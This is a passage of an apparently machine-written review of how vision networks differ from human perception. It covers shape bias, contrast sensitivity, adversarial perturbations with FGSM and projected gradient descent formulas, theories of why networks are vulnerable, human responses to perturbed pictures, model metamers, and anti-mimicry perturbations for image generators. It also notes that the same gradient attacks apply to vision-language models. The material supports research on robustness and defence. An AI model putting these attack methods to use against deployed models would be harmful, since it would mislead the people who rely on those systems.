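| Which regions of a picture help to recognise the object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| How similar distorted patches look | about 0.6 |
| Errors on altered pictures | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture, taking accuracy into account | 0.5 to 0.6 |
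| How people's answers spread over categories | 0.8 |

In 2021, Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a classifier did, but the two networks had different designs. In the later gloss test, which held the design fixed, the purely discriminative model did better than the purely generative one, and the model with α = 0.5 did better than either 2021 network.

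Nine of the 11 models lie between the extremes, so if each test's winner were random, all six winners would be intermediate about 30% of the time, or (9/11)⁶. The way agreement rises and falls with α is better evidence than the number of intermediate winners. The purely generative model is at a disadvantage on any test that requires a label, because its training never taught it which score belongs to which category. Chang Ortega and colleagues call its shape bias unreliable for this reason.

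Imagen may also be closer to the middle of the scale than to the generative end. The sum of log p(x) and log p(y | x) is the log-probability of a picture together with its label, and Imagen learned pictures together with captions. A best match in the middle is therefore not evidence against generators like Imagen.

The experiment was small by current standards. The networks were convolutional, and those trained on ImageNet worked on latents from an autoencoder to save computation, yet a single run could take up to five days. Each setting had only two or three runs. The best intermediate models reached a shape bias of about 70%, and their error consistency stayed below that of Imagen and Stable Diffusion. It is unknown whether the best balance would be the same in a model of Imagen's size.

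### What survives of the claim for generators

The best-supported part of the 2023 claim is that generative training favours shape. Stable Diffusion and Parti had a human-like shape bias without the shrunken input, and in the joint models shape bias rose with α although every model trained on ImageNet received the same latents. Chang Ortega and colleagues also used the trained models to adjust cue-conflict pictures towards higher probability before labelling them. This raised shape bias further when α was 0.3 or more but had almost no effect at α = 0. The adjustment weakened fine texture and kept the overall shape, so generative training may give a network the same preference for coarse structure that blurring produces in a classifier.

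These studies do not show that generators make more human-like errors than classifiers, because that result depended on Imagen, and a classifier with blurred input makes errors that are more human-like still. To find out whether generative training contributes anything else, researchers could test one generator on the same pictures at several resolutions, alongside a classifier trained on the same captioned pictures as the generator. None of these studies did this or tested a generator as recent as the one behind Vision Banana.

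## Why can a change too small for people to see alter a model's answer?

The blurring experiments suggest that classifiers use fine detail that people hardly see in a 200-millisecond glimpse. People can't see some differences between pictures no matter how long they look. An adversarial perturbation, which is a change computed to alter a model's output, is often one of these. Whether people notice it depends on its size, its pattern and the picture it is added to.

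### How faint a pattern can people see?

Vision scientists usually measure this with stripes on a plain grey background. The contrast of the stripes is

contrast = (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the luminances (roughly, the amounts of light) of the lightest and darkest points. An observer compares a striped picture with a plain one and says which has the stripes. The lowest contrast at which people reliably succeed is the detection threshold. More generally, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest change in any property that people reliably detect.

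The threshold for seeing stripes depends on how fine they are. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts people's peak sensitivity at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, where a cycle is one light stripe and one dark one. A modern monitor typically shows about 60 pixels per degree, so people are best at seeing stripes that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next have 30 cycles per degree, and the eye's optics blur away much of their contrast. Doubling the viewing distance doubles the number of cycles per degree, so a pattern that people see easily up close may vanish from farther away.

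Whether people notice a change also depends on its size and the brightness of the background. A larger patch of stripes is easier to detect, up to a limit. In bright light, the just-noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the background luminance, a rule called Weber's law. If that fraction is 1%, a person needs 1 extra unit of light to notice a difference on a background of 100 units, and 2 on a background of 200. Picture files partly compensate by spacing their colour values more closely in the dark range.

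Texture can hide a pattern that would be visible on a plain background. This effect, called masking, is strongest when the texture and the pattern have similar frequencies and orientations. As the contrast of the texture rises, so does the contrast at which people can detect the added pattern. Faint stripes may therefore show up on the wall behind a cat but disappear in its fur. (A very faint texture that lines up exactly with the pattern can have the opposite effect and make it easier to detect.)

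The smallest step in grey that an ordinary picture file can hold is a single value, such as from 128 to 129. On a standard display, stripes that alternate between those two values have a contrast of about 0.8%. Cai and colleagues found that such steps are often larger than the smallest contrast people can detect, so they altered the networks in their study to accept fractional colour values.

### Budget, PSNR and LPIPS

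Researchers usually limit an adversarial perturbation with a budget, written ε. If δᵢ is the change to colour value i, the rule is

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Papers that scale colours from 0 to 1 write a budget of 4 out of 255 as 4/255, or about 0.016.

PSNR, the measure used earlier for rebuilt pictures, averages over the whole picture instead. If every colour value moves by exactly 4, the root-mean-square error is also 4, and

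PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / 4) ≈ 36 dB

The last column of the table gives the contrast of grey stripes that use the whole budget.

| Budget, out of 255 | PSNR if every value changes by the full budget | Contrast of stripes between 128 − ε and 128 + ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 dB | 2% |
| 2 | 42.1 dB | 3% |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 7% |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 13% |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 27% |

Three changes with the same budget of 4 and the same PSNR can differ in how visible they are. Stripes that repeat every 20 pixels would be easy to see on a blank wall, because their contrast is about eight times that of the 128-and-129 stripes. If each value moves up or down by 4 at random, much of the pattern is too fine to see well, and fur would mask part of the rest. Adding 4 to every value only makes the picture slightly lighter.

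Two changes with nearly the same PSNR can also have very different budgets. Turning 12 pixels from black to white changes 36 of the 150,528 colour values by 255 each. The root-mean-square error is 255 × √(36 / 150,528) ≈ 3.9, which gives a PSNR of 36.2 dB, but anyone would notice 12 white dots on a black cat.

LPIPS, the perceptual loss described earlier, tries to come closer to what people see. It scales the network's features at each position to length 1, subtracts one picture's features from the other's, and computes

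LPIPS = Σ_l (1 / N_l) Σ_p ‖ w_l ⊙ (a_lp − b_lp) ‖²

Here a_lp and b_lp are the two pictures' features at layer l and position p, N_l is the number of positions, w_l holds one weight per feature, fitted to human judgements, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Identical pictures score 0. But LPIPS depends on a network that may respond strongly to changes people can't see, so a perturbation can raise the score without making the picture look any worse.

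### Are networks simply better at seeing faint patterns?

Cai and colleagues tested 45 encoders on the patterns that vision scientists use to test people. They measured the angle between each encoder's features for a plain grey picture and its features for the same picture with a faint pattern added. None of the encoders followed the human sensitivity curve. They tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their responses varied irregularly with frequency. The encoders came closest to people on masking, where DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly matched the human results.

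A tiny change can therefore make a network give a wrong answer even if the network is no better than people at detecting faint patterns. Ordinary low-contrast stripes and noise may hardly change its features, while another pattern of the same size, which an attacker has to find, changes them a lot.

### Computing an adversarial perturbation

Let x be the picture, y its correct label and L the loss. An attacker who wants any wrong answer looks for the change δ that solves

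maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

while keeping all colour values between 0 and 255. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t minimises L(x + δ, t) instead. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, count an altered picture as an adversarial example if the classifier's label changes and a person would still label it correctly. By this definition, people may be able to see the change.

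Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss for each colour value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Suppose three colour values have slopes of 0.02, −0.001 and 0.3. With ε = 4, the method changes them by +4, −4 and +4, and the loss rises by about 4 × (0.02 + 0.001 + 0.3) = 1.28. The value with the smallest slope also moves by the full 4, because the budget ε limits each value separately. In one example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph, using a budget equal to the smallest colour step an ordinary picture file can store.

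The slopes describe only the immediate surroundings of the original picture, so they become less accurate as the picture changes. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the nearest allowed value. With α = 1 and ε = 4, a value that starts at 100 can rise to 104 in four steps. A fifth upward step leaves it at 104, but if its slope changes sign, it moves back down. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps of size ε/4 and ran the search from five different starting points.

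*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports a study in which one-step perturbations gave a classifier an error rate of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for maximum perturbation sizes from 2 to 32. Raising the maximum 16-fold did little extra damage, probably because the slopes at the original picture no longer pointed the right way for such a large step.

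Neither method requires the output to be a category. A vision-language model also computes its answer from the colour values in differentiable steps, so an attacker with access to the model's weights can compute slopes for that answer in the same way.

### Many small effects in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly and pictures contain a great many numbers. The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of the colour values, w · x. A perturbation changes it by w · δ. If every weight has size m and there are n values, the largest possible change within the budget comes from matching the sign of every δᵢ to that of its weight:

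largest change = ε · m · n

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is only

typical change = ε · m · √n

The aligned perturbation moves the score √n times as far as random signs typically do, where n is the number of colour values. A 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values, so √n is about 388. If the weights have size 0.001 and every colour value changes by 4, the aligned perturbation moves the score by 602, while random signs typically move it by about 1.6. To match the aligned perturbation, random noise would have to change each value by about 1,550, far beyond the range of colours.

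If this account is right, random noise should do little harm, and training on it should bring little benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues did find little benefit. A network trained on ordinary handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial examples, while two trained on digits with random noise mislabelled 86.2% and 90.4%. Both the noise and the adversarial changes could shift each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large, although people can still read the digits.

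The linear account also suggests why perturbations computed on one model often transfer to another. If two networks both resemble the linear classifier that best fits the training pictures, changing a picture in the same direction will mislead both. Goodfellow and colleagues gave one network's adversarial examples to a simple linear classifier. When both models mislabelled an example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. With a strongly non-linear classifier in place of the linear one, the figure was 54.3%. Learning to generate pictures didn't prevent these errors. One generative model mislabelled under 1% of ordinary digits but 97.5% of adversarial ones.

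*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity directly. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures, but their slopes change at the borders between regions. The strict linear account requires a picture and its adversarial copy to lie in the same region. In the paper's tests, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more borders than a comparable path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation. It refutes the strict version, but a network could still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many borders if its slopes changed little at each one.

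A deeper problem is that we can't tell from the arithmetic how far a score must move to change the label. Suppose an engineer enlarges every picture by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block and keeps the weights the same size. The largest possible effect of a perturbation grows fourfold, but so does the difference between the scores of a typical cat and a typical dog, so the classifier is no easier to mislead. The human retina also has over 100 million light-sensitive cells, so having many inputs can't be enough to make a system vulnerable. Vulnerability depends on whether a network gives weight to directions in which real pictures of different categories hardly differ, and the linear account doesn't explain why it would.

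### Predictive patterns that people do not use

A network gives weight to such directions partly because they help it find the right label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that ordinary photographs contain patterns that are associated with particular categories but that small changes can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with visible features such as ears and tails.

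Their definition uses two categories, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature f, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has changed each picture as harmfully as the budget allows:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose a feature for furriness averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower that average by 0.1. At 0.7, the feature still points to the right label. A feature for a faint pattern of pixels might average only 0.3, and the attacker might be able to lower it by 0.9, to −0.6, where it points to the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call the second kind a non-robust feature.

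"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a test of the idea in which researchers trained classifiers on pictures with labels that look wrong. For each photograph in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, they chose another category and changed the photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier would give it that label. They then stored the altered photograph under the new label. A dog that the classifier now called a cat was labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on only these altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

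| Training collection | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. Since nothing a person could see in the training pictures matched the labels, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to identify them. The last row is a harder test because every dog is labelled "cat", so a classifier that learned from the visible dogs would get real dogs wrong. The new classifiers still labelled many unaltered pictures correctly, so they had learned at least partly from the perturbations. With random labels, some visible evidence for the new label can leak into the altered pictures, but a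 separate analysis by Gabriel Goh, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that this accounts for only a small amount of accuracy.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist perturbations. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. When they rebuilt the pictures using an ordinary network's features instead, the same training produced an accurate classifier with almost no robustness. The training pictures therefore affect how vulnerable a network becomes, even when the training method stays the same.

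If different networks learn the same non-robust features, perturbations that mislead one should also mislead the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often misled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

However, not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer between models, and a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about real pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. It also repeated the relabelling experiment and found that networks can learn non-robust features even when the visible content points to another label. Both kinds of adversarial example evidently exist, and Ilyas and colleagues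 allow for other causes. Their account also doesn't explain what the predictive patterns look like or why people don't use them.

### Wider frequency channels

People may ignore some of these patterns because they don't use those frequencies to recognise objects. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which frequencies 14 people and 76 networks rely on. They converted ImageNet pictures to grey, lowered their contrast and added random noise in one of seven frequency bands. The people and networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, with no time limit for the people. For each band, the researchers found the amount of noise that reduced accuracy to 50%. The less noise this took, the more the person or network relied on that band.

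They measured the width of the range in octaves. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 to 56 cycles per picture is one octave and 7 to 112 is four. People used a range one octave wide, about the same as for reading letters. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at frequencies that didn't affect people could still reduce a network's accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial perturbations had most of their strength at high frequencies, which is consistent with this result.

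Among networks trained to different degrees on adversarial examples, Subramanian and colleagues found that the more robust networks had wider channels, and one had the widest channel of all 76 networks in the study. If wide channels caused the vulnerability, the more robust networks should have had narrower ones. Across all 76 networks, channel width did not significantly predict robustness.

Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, but their results give little support for this. Their experiment also used random noise, and a network's tolerance of random noise in a band is weak evidence of how small a computed perturbation in that band could be and still change its answer. Frequency can help explain why people overlook some perturbations, but it doesn't explain why the network's answer changes.

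### Features that share directions

In 2025, two groups looked for the cause in the way networks store features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has numbers, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. If h is the representation, aᵢ the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1, then reading out feature j gives

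vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum at the end is interference from other features. It is usually small because an ordinary picture activates few features at once, and some of their effects cancel. An attacker can change many features slightly so that their effects add up. If 50 features each overlap with "dog" by 0.1 or −0.1, raising those with positive overlap by 0.2 and lowering the others by 0.2 raises the reading for "dog" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. This is the same kind of sum as in the linear account, but over features instead of pixels.

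To see how this can change a label, suppose a network has only two numbers to store evidence for four categories. It stores the evidence for cat minus the evidence for truck in the first, and the evidence for dog minus the evidence for ship in the second, because photographs rarely contain both members of either pair. It labels the picture "cat" if the first number is larger and "dog" if the second is.

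| Evidence for | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | −0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dog | 0.70 | +0.12 | 0.82 |
| Truck | 0.10 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Ship | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Cat minus truck | 0.90 | | 0.66 |
| Dog minus ship | 0.50 | | 0.74 |

The evidence for a cat is still the strongest, but the network now outputs "dog". Half of the shift came from the changes to truck and ship, which have nothing to do with the difference between cats and dogs. If the network had used four separate numbers, the same changes would have left "cat" ahead.

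Stevinson and colleagues derived the most effective perturbation for simple linear networks of this kind. If W turns the input into the representation, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the present and the wanted category, then for a limit on the total squared change

δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_k − w_j)

They trained such networks on artificial data in which the true category is always the one with the most evidence, then attacked them with projected gradient descent. The perturbations found by the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. In networks with as many numbers as categories, which did not need superposition, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

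The experiments with artificial data also tested whether perturbations that worked on one network transferred to others. When evidence for different categories occurred independently, networks arranged their directions differently from one training run to the next, and only 5% of these perturbations transferred. When the data contained strong correlations, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

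Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 pictures, with a narrow layer before the classifier. They used the overlaps between the categories' directions to predict the side effects of each perturbation. For instance, a perturbation that changed the model's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had only 2 numbers to represent the ten categories, and 0.16 when it had 10.

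The researchers calculated the low figure from successful attacks, so perturbations still misled the networks that had enough numbers for every category. Overlap at the last layer can't be the main reason those attacks worked, although features in earlier layers may also interfere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the analysis of deep networks measured correlations and did not apply the formula to features from intermediate layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

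Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to represent them. In small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and the networks became easier to mislead. Making the networks harder to mislead, by training them on adversarial examples, also reduced superposition.

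Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a full-sized network is less direct. Nobody can count the true features of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, so they trained sparse autoencoders on it and took a low reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The error was lower for versions of ResNet-18 that resist perturbations. At the network's last stage, pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated an average of 351 of the sparse autoencoder's features, compared with 126 for unaltered pictures. But pictures altered by the one-step method activated only 128. They think this is because projected gradient descent is the stronger attack, but the result also means that a successful attack may not need to activate many extra features.

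Gorton and Lewis also interpret the relabelling experiment differently from Ilyas and colleagues, who take a perturbation towards "cat" to be a faint pattern that real cats have. Gorton and Lewis think it combines features that interfere with those for cats. A new network could learn from such perturbations if its own features overlap in similar ways, so the experiment doesn't decide between the two explanations. A better test would reduce superposition throughout a full-sized network without changing its training pictures, but Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this. If the network were still as easy to mislead, the patterns in the pictures would be the more likely cause.

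## Do changes made to mislead models affect people too?

By definition, a person still gives an adversarial example its original label, but the perturbation may still have a weaker effect on that person. Experimenters have tested this since 2018. If people respond to the same perturbations as models but less strongly, the two differ in degree. They differ in kind if a change that determines a model's answer has no effect on people, or if a change that looks enormous to people leaves the model's features unchanged. Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so experimenters compute perturbations on networks and test whether they transfer to people.

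### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed each perturbation on ten convolutional classifiers at once, because a change that misleads many networks is more likely to mislead another observer. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, which kept the perturbations from depending on detail that people could not see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, enough for people to notice.

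In each session, a participant chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns of 20 milliseconds each. With longer viewing, people make so few errors that a small effect would not show. Brief viewing also leaves less time for later stages of vision in the brain to send signals back to earlier ones, so the brain's processing should be more like that of a network in which information flows only forwards.

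A perturbation could cause errors just by degrading the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and his co-authors turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The inverted perturbations changed the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. The 38 participants were each tested on one or more of the three category pairs, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average rise in the error rate, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66.

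Another condition gives better evidence that the perturbations pushed people towards a particular category. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with a budget of 40, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers were wrong, so if the perturbation had only made the picture harder to recognise, it should not have favoured either. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the perturbation's target category more than half the time.

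People with no time limit generally still named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback signals in the brain may protect them, but also that people may be vulnerable to other perturbations that can't be found using these networks. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) studied ordinary recognition errors and concluded, as their title says, that *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. This counts against the related idea that people and networks process pictures alike at first and diverge only later. The perturbations also still had some effect when people could look for longer. In a later test with cats and dogs and no time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9% with inverted ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may have come from perturbations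 covering up useful parts of the picture.

### Choosing between two altered pictures

Veerabadran and his co-authors, most of them at Google and Google DeepMind, then ran three experiments with nearly 400 participants each. They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and did not limit viewing time. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Both copies showed the same object, so the object could not explain a preference for one copy.

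| Original | First copy | Second copy | Choices above 50% that followed the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Altered to be more like "cat" | Altered to be less like "cat" | 3 to 5 points |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat" | Given the same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | Altered towards "cat" | Altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals across all budgets and categories (such as "cat" and "truck"). The effect grew with the budget but was already reliable at a budget of 2.

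Each experiment addresses a weakness in another. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the mirrored copy has a perturbation of the same strength, but the copy altered towards "cat" looked more distorted, so people might have chosen it for that reason. A separate test found that they had not. In the third, participants saw the same pair in separate blocks of trials, picking the more cat-like copy in one block and the more truck-like copy in the other. Their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for sharp or distorted pictures would not explain.

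People made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, even when each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels out of 255. When participants instead had to choose between two pictures, they typically felt their choices were arbitrary, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*.

At a budget of 2, people's choices in the third experiment followed the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations. If both guessed whenever the perturbation did not determine their choice, it determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's. The perturbations biased both in the same direction, which supports a difference of degree, though a very large one. Pictures that strongly biased the network also tended to bias people more, but the correlations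 were only 0.13 to 0.29, so the perturbations that were effective on one were often not effective on the other.

People can also agree with a machine in a forced choice by making educated guesses. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial pictures, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and that participants were guessing from features such as colour and from the few answers on offer. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. This objection is weaker for the paired-choice experiments, where both pictures have almost the same colours, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no published direct replication of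 them.

At a budget of 16, perturbations computed with an attention-based network made pictures look more like the named category to people than perturbations computed with a convolutional network did. The attention-based network's perturbations contained more edges, often along the contours of the original object, so people may have been responding to slight changes of shape.

### Perturbations from robust networks

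Changes made using robust networks, which resist perturbations because they were trained on adversarially altered pictures, affect people much more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs of animals using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards, and chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and crab.

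The limit in this study applied to the total size of the change rather than to each colour value. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, the rule was

√(Σᵢ δᵢ²) ≤ 30

Dividing 30 by √150,528 (about 388) gives a root-mean-square change of 0.077 per colour value, or about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Individual values can change by much more.

At this limit, perturbations from the best robust network stopped people from naming the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbation aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, where chance is about 11%. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in real photographs of the target category up to the same limit.

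| Experiment | Viewing time | Size of the change, out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | At most 32 per value | Error rate up by 4 to 9 points |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | Unlimited | At most 2 per value | 52% chose the intended copy (chance 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | About 20 per value, root mean square | 60% chose the intended category (chance 11%) |

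Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small because random changes of the same total size hardly affect recognition, and because two natural photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. But the changes are clearly visible, and about ten times as large as the smallest in the paired-choice experiments. The disruption changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain it. With changes this large, a person who answers "dog" may simply be reporting dog-like features that the network has added to the picture. In that case, the altered picture no longer fits the usual definition of an adversarial example.

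People needed a change about twice as large as a second robust network of the same type did for the same disruption, which is a difference of degree. Their difference from the ordinary network seems to be one of kind, because the changes that most affect its answers barely affect people's, even at this size. The paired-choice results, in which perturbations from ordinary networks did sway people, do not necessarily conflict with this. Those perturbations came from several networks at once, and choosing between two nearly identical copies can reveal a much weaker influence than naming one picture.

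Later evidence on robust networks is mixed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal observation, made on small pictures, that successful attacks on one robust system within a budget of 8 "not infrequently" also changed what people saw. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite new work in which pictures computed on adversarially trained networks controlled activity in primate visual cortex better than pictures from ordinary networks.

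Their own experiment shows how far robust networks still are from people. They took four classifiers trained to resist misleading changes within a budget of 4, and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two categories, with no time limit. The classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

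The classifiers' figures look worse than they are, because the four were bound to average about 50%. When two classifiers give opposite answers to every picture, their rates of agreement with people must add up to 100%. The experiment could have found one classifier that people sided with, but it didn't. The results for 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, are more informative. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people significantly more. Robust training makes a network's answers stable close to ordinary photographs, and these pictures could lie well outside that range.

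### Pictures that only the model recognises

The reverse experiment looks for large changes to a picture that don't change a model's response. The resulting pictures are called model metamers, after the term in colour vision for physically different lights that look the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the cells of the eye.

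A network has metamers because different inputs can produce the same features. Suppose a feature adds up four brightness values. A ramp of (10, 20, 30, 40) and a flat patch of (25, 25, 25, 25) both give 100. If a layer holds only this feature, every later layer will produce the same result for the ramp and the patch.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran the experiment described near the start, in which people could hardly recognise pictures matched to a photograph at a deep layer. They started each picture from random noise and used the slopes for the colour values to bring its features closer to the photograph's. They kept a picture only if its features matched the photograph's far better than two unrelated pictures' features match each other, and if the network gave it the same label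 as the photograph. The features of the picture and the photograph then also nearly match at every later layer, but may still differ at earlier ones.

Each network recognised its own late-layer metamers as easily as the photographs. People found these metamers no easier to recognise when the network had been trained without labels or on pictures with altered textures. Training on altered textures makes a network rely more on shape, so reliance on texture is not the cause of people's difficulty. Training on adversarial perturbations made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random changes of equal size did not.

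These results are stronger evidence of a difference in kind than any of the adversarial results. Making people more sensitive to faint patterns, or the network less sensitive, would not remove the mismatch, because the network's late layers discard differences that people need to recognise the object.

Like people, other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the ones they could recognise tended to be those that people could. Each network evidently ignores some differences between pictures that other networks don't, in addition to those its task allows it to ignore. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found the same with a different method of searching for pictures that a network treats as equivalent. People recognised such pictures more easily when they came from a robust ResNet-50 than from an ordinary one, but even the robust network's pictures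 were still partly specific to that network.

If the peculiarities differ between networks, matching several networks at once should cancel many of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this. Late-layer metamers of single networks were again unrecognisable, but those matched to a group of convolutional networks could be recognisable and look natural. Metamers matched to groups of ordinary transformers were neither recognisable nor natural-looking, while those matched to groups of robust transformers looked natural but were hard to recognise.

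Individual people may have metamers that other people could not recognise. Feather and colleagues could not test this, because making such pictures requires access to the observer's internal activity. They doubt that recognition has to involve such peculiarities, because changing a network's training or design removed many of them. Even if people can recognise a network's metamers, the network may not be human-like. For example, a network that only copied every pixel unchanged from layer to layer would produce perfectly recognisable metamers, but it could not recognise anything.

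## How do invisible changes disrupt image generators, and how well do they hold up?

Adversarial perturbations can change a classifier's label or sway a person's choice. The owner of a picture can also add one before posting it, to limit what an image generator can do with the picture. These protective perturbations have three main uses. Artists apply Glaze to keep generators from learning their style, and Nightshade to damage what generators learn about a word. PhotoGuard and VETO are meant to block edits of a single picture.

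### Hindering the imitation of a style

People who want a generator to imitate an artist usually fine-tune it on the artist's work. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) describes how someone did this with a small set of works by the American illustrator Hollie Mengert. Pictures that closely imitated her style then circulated without credit.

Fine-tuning pairs each work with a prompt that contains a made-up word, such as "a painting of sks style", and lowers the usual denoising loss L(x), the squared error in predicting the noise added to a work x. Afterwards, the word "sks" calls up the style in any prompt. A single artwork can be enough for this, according to Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*

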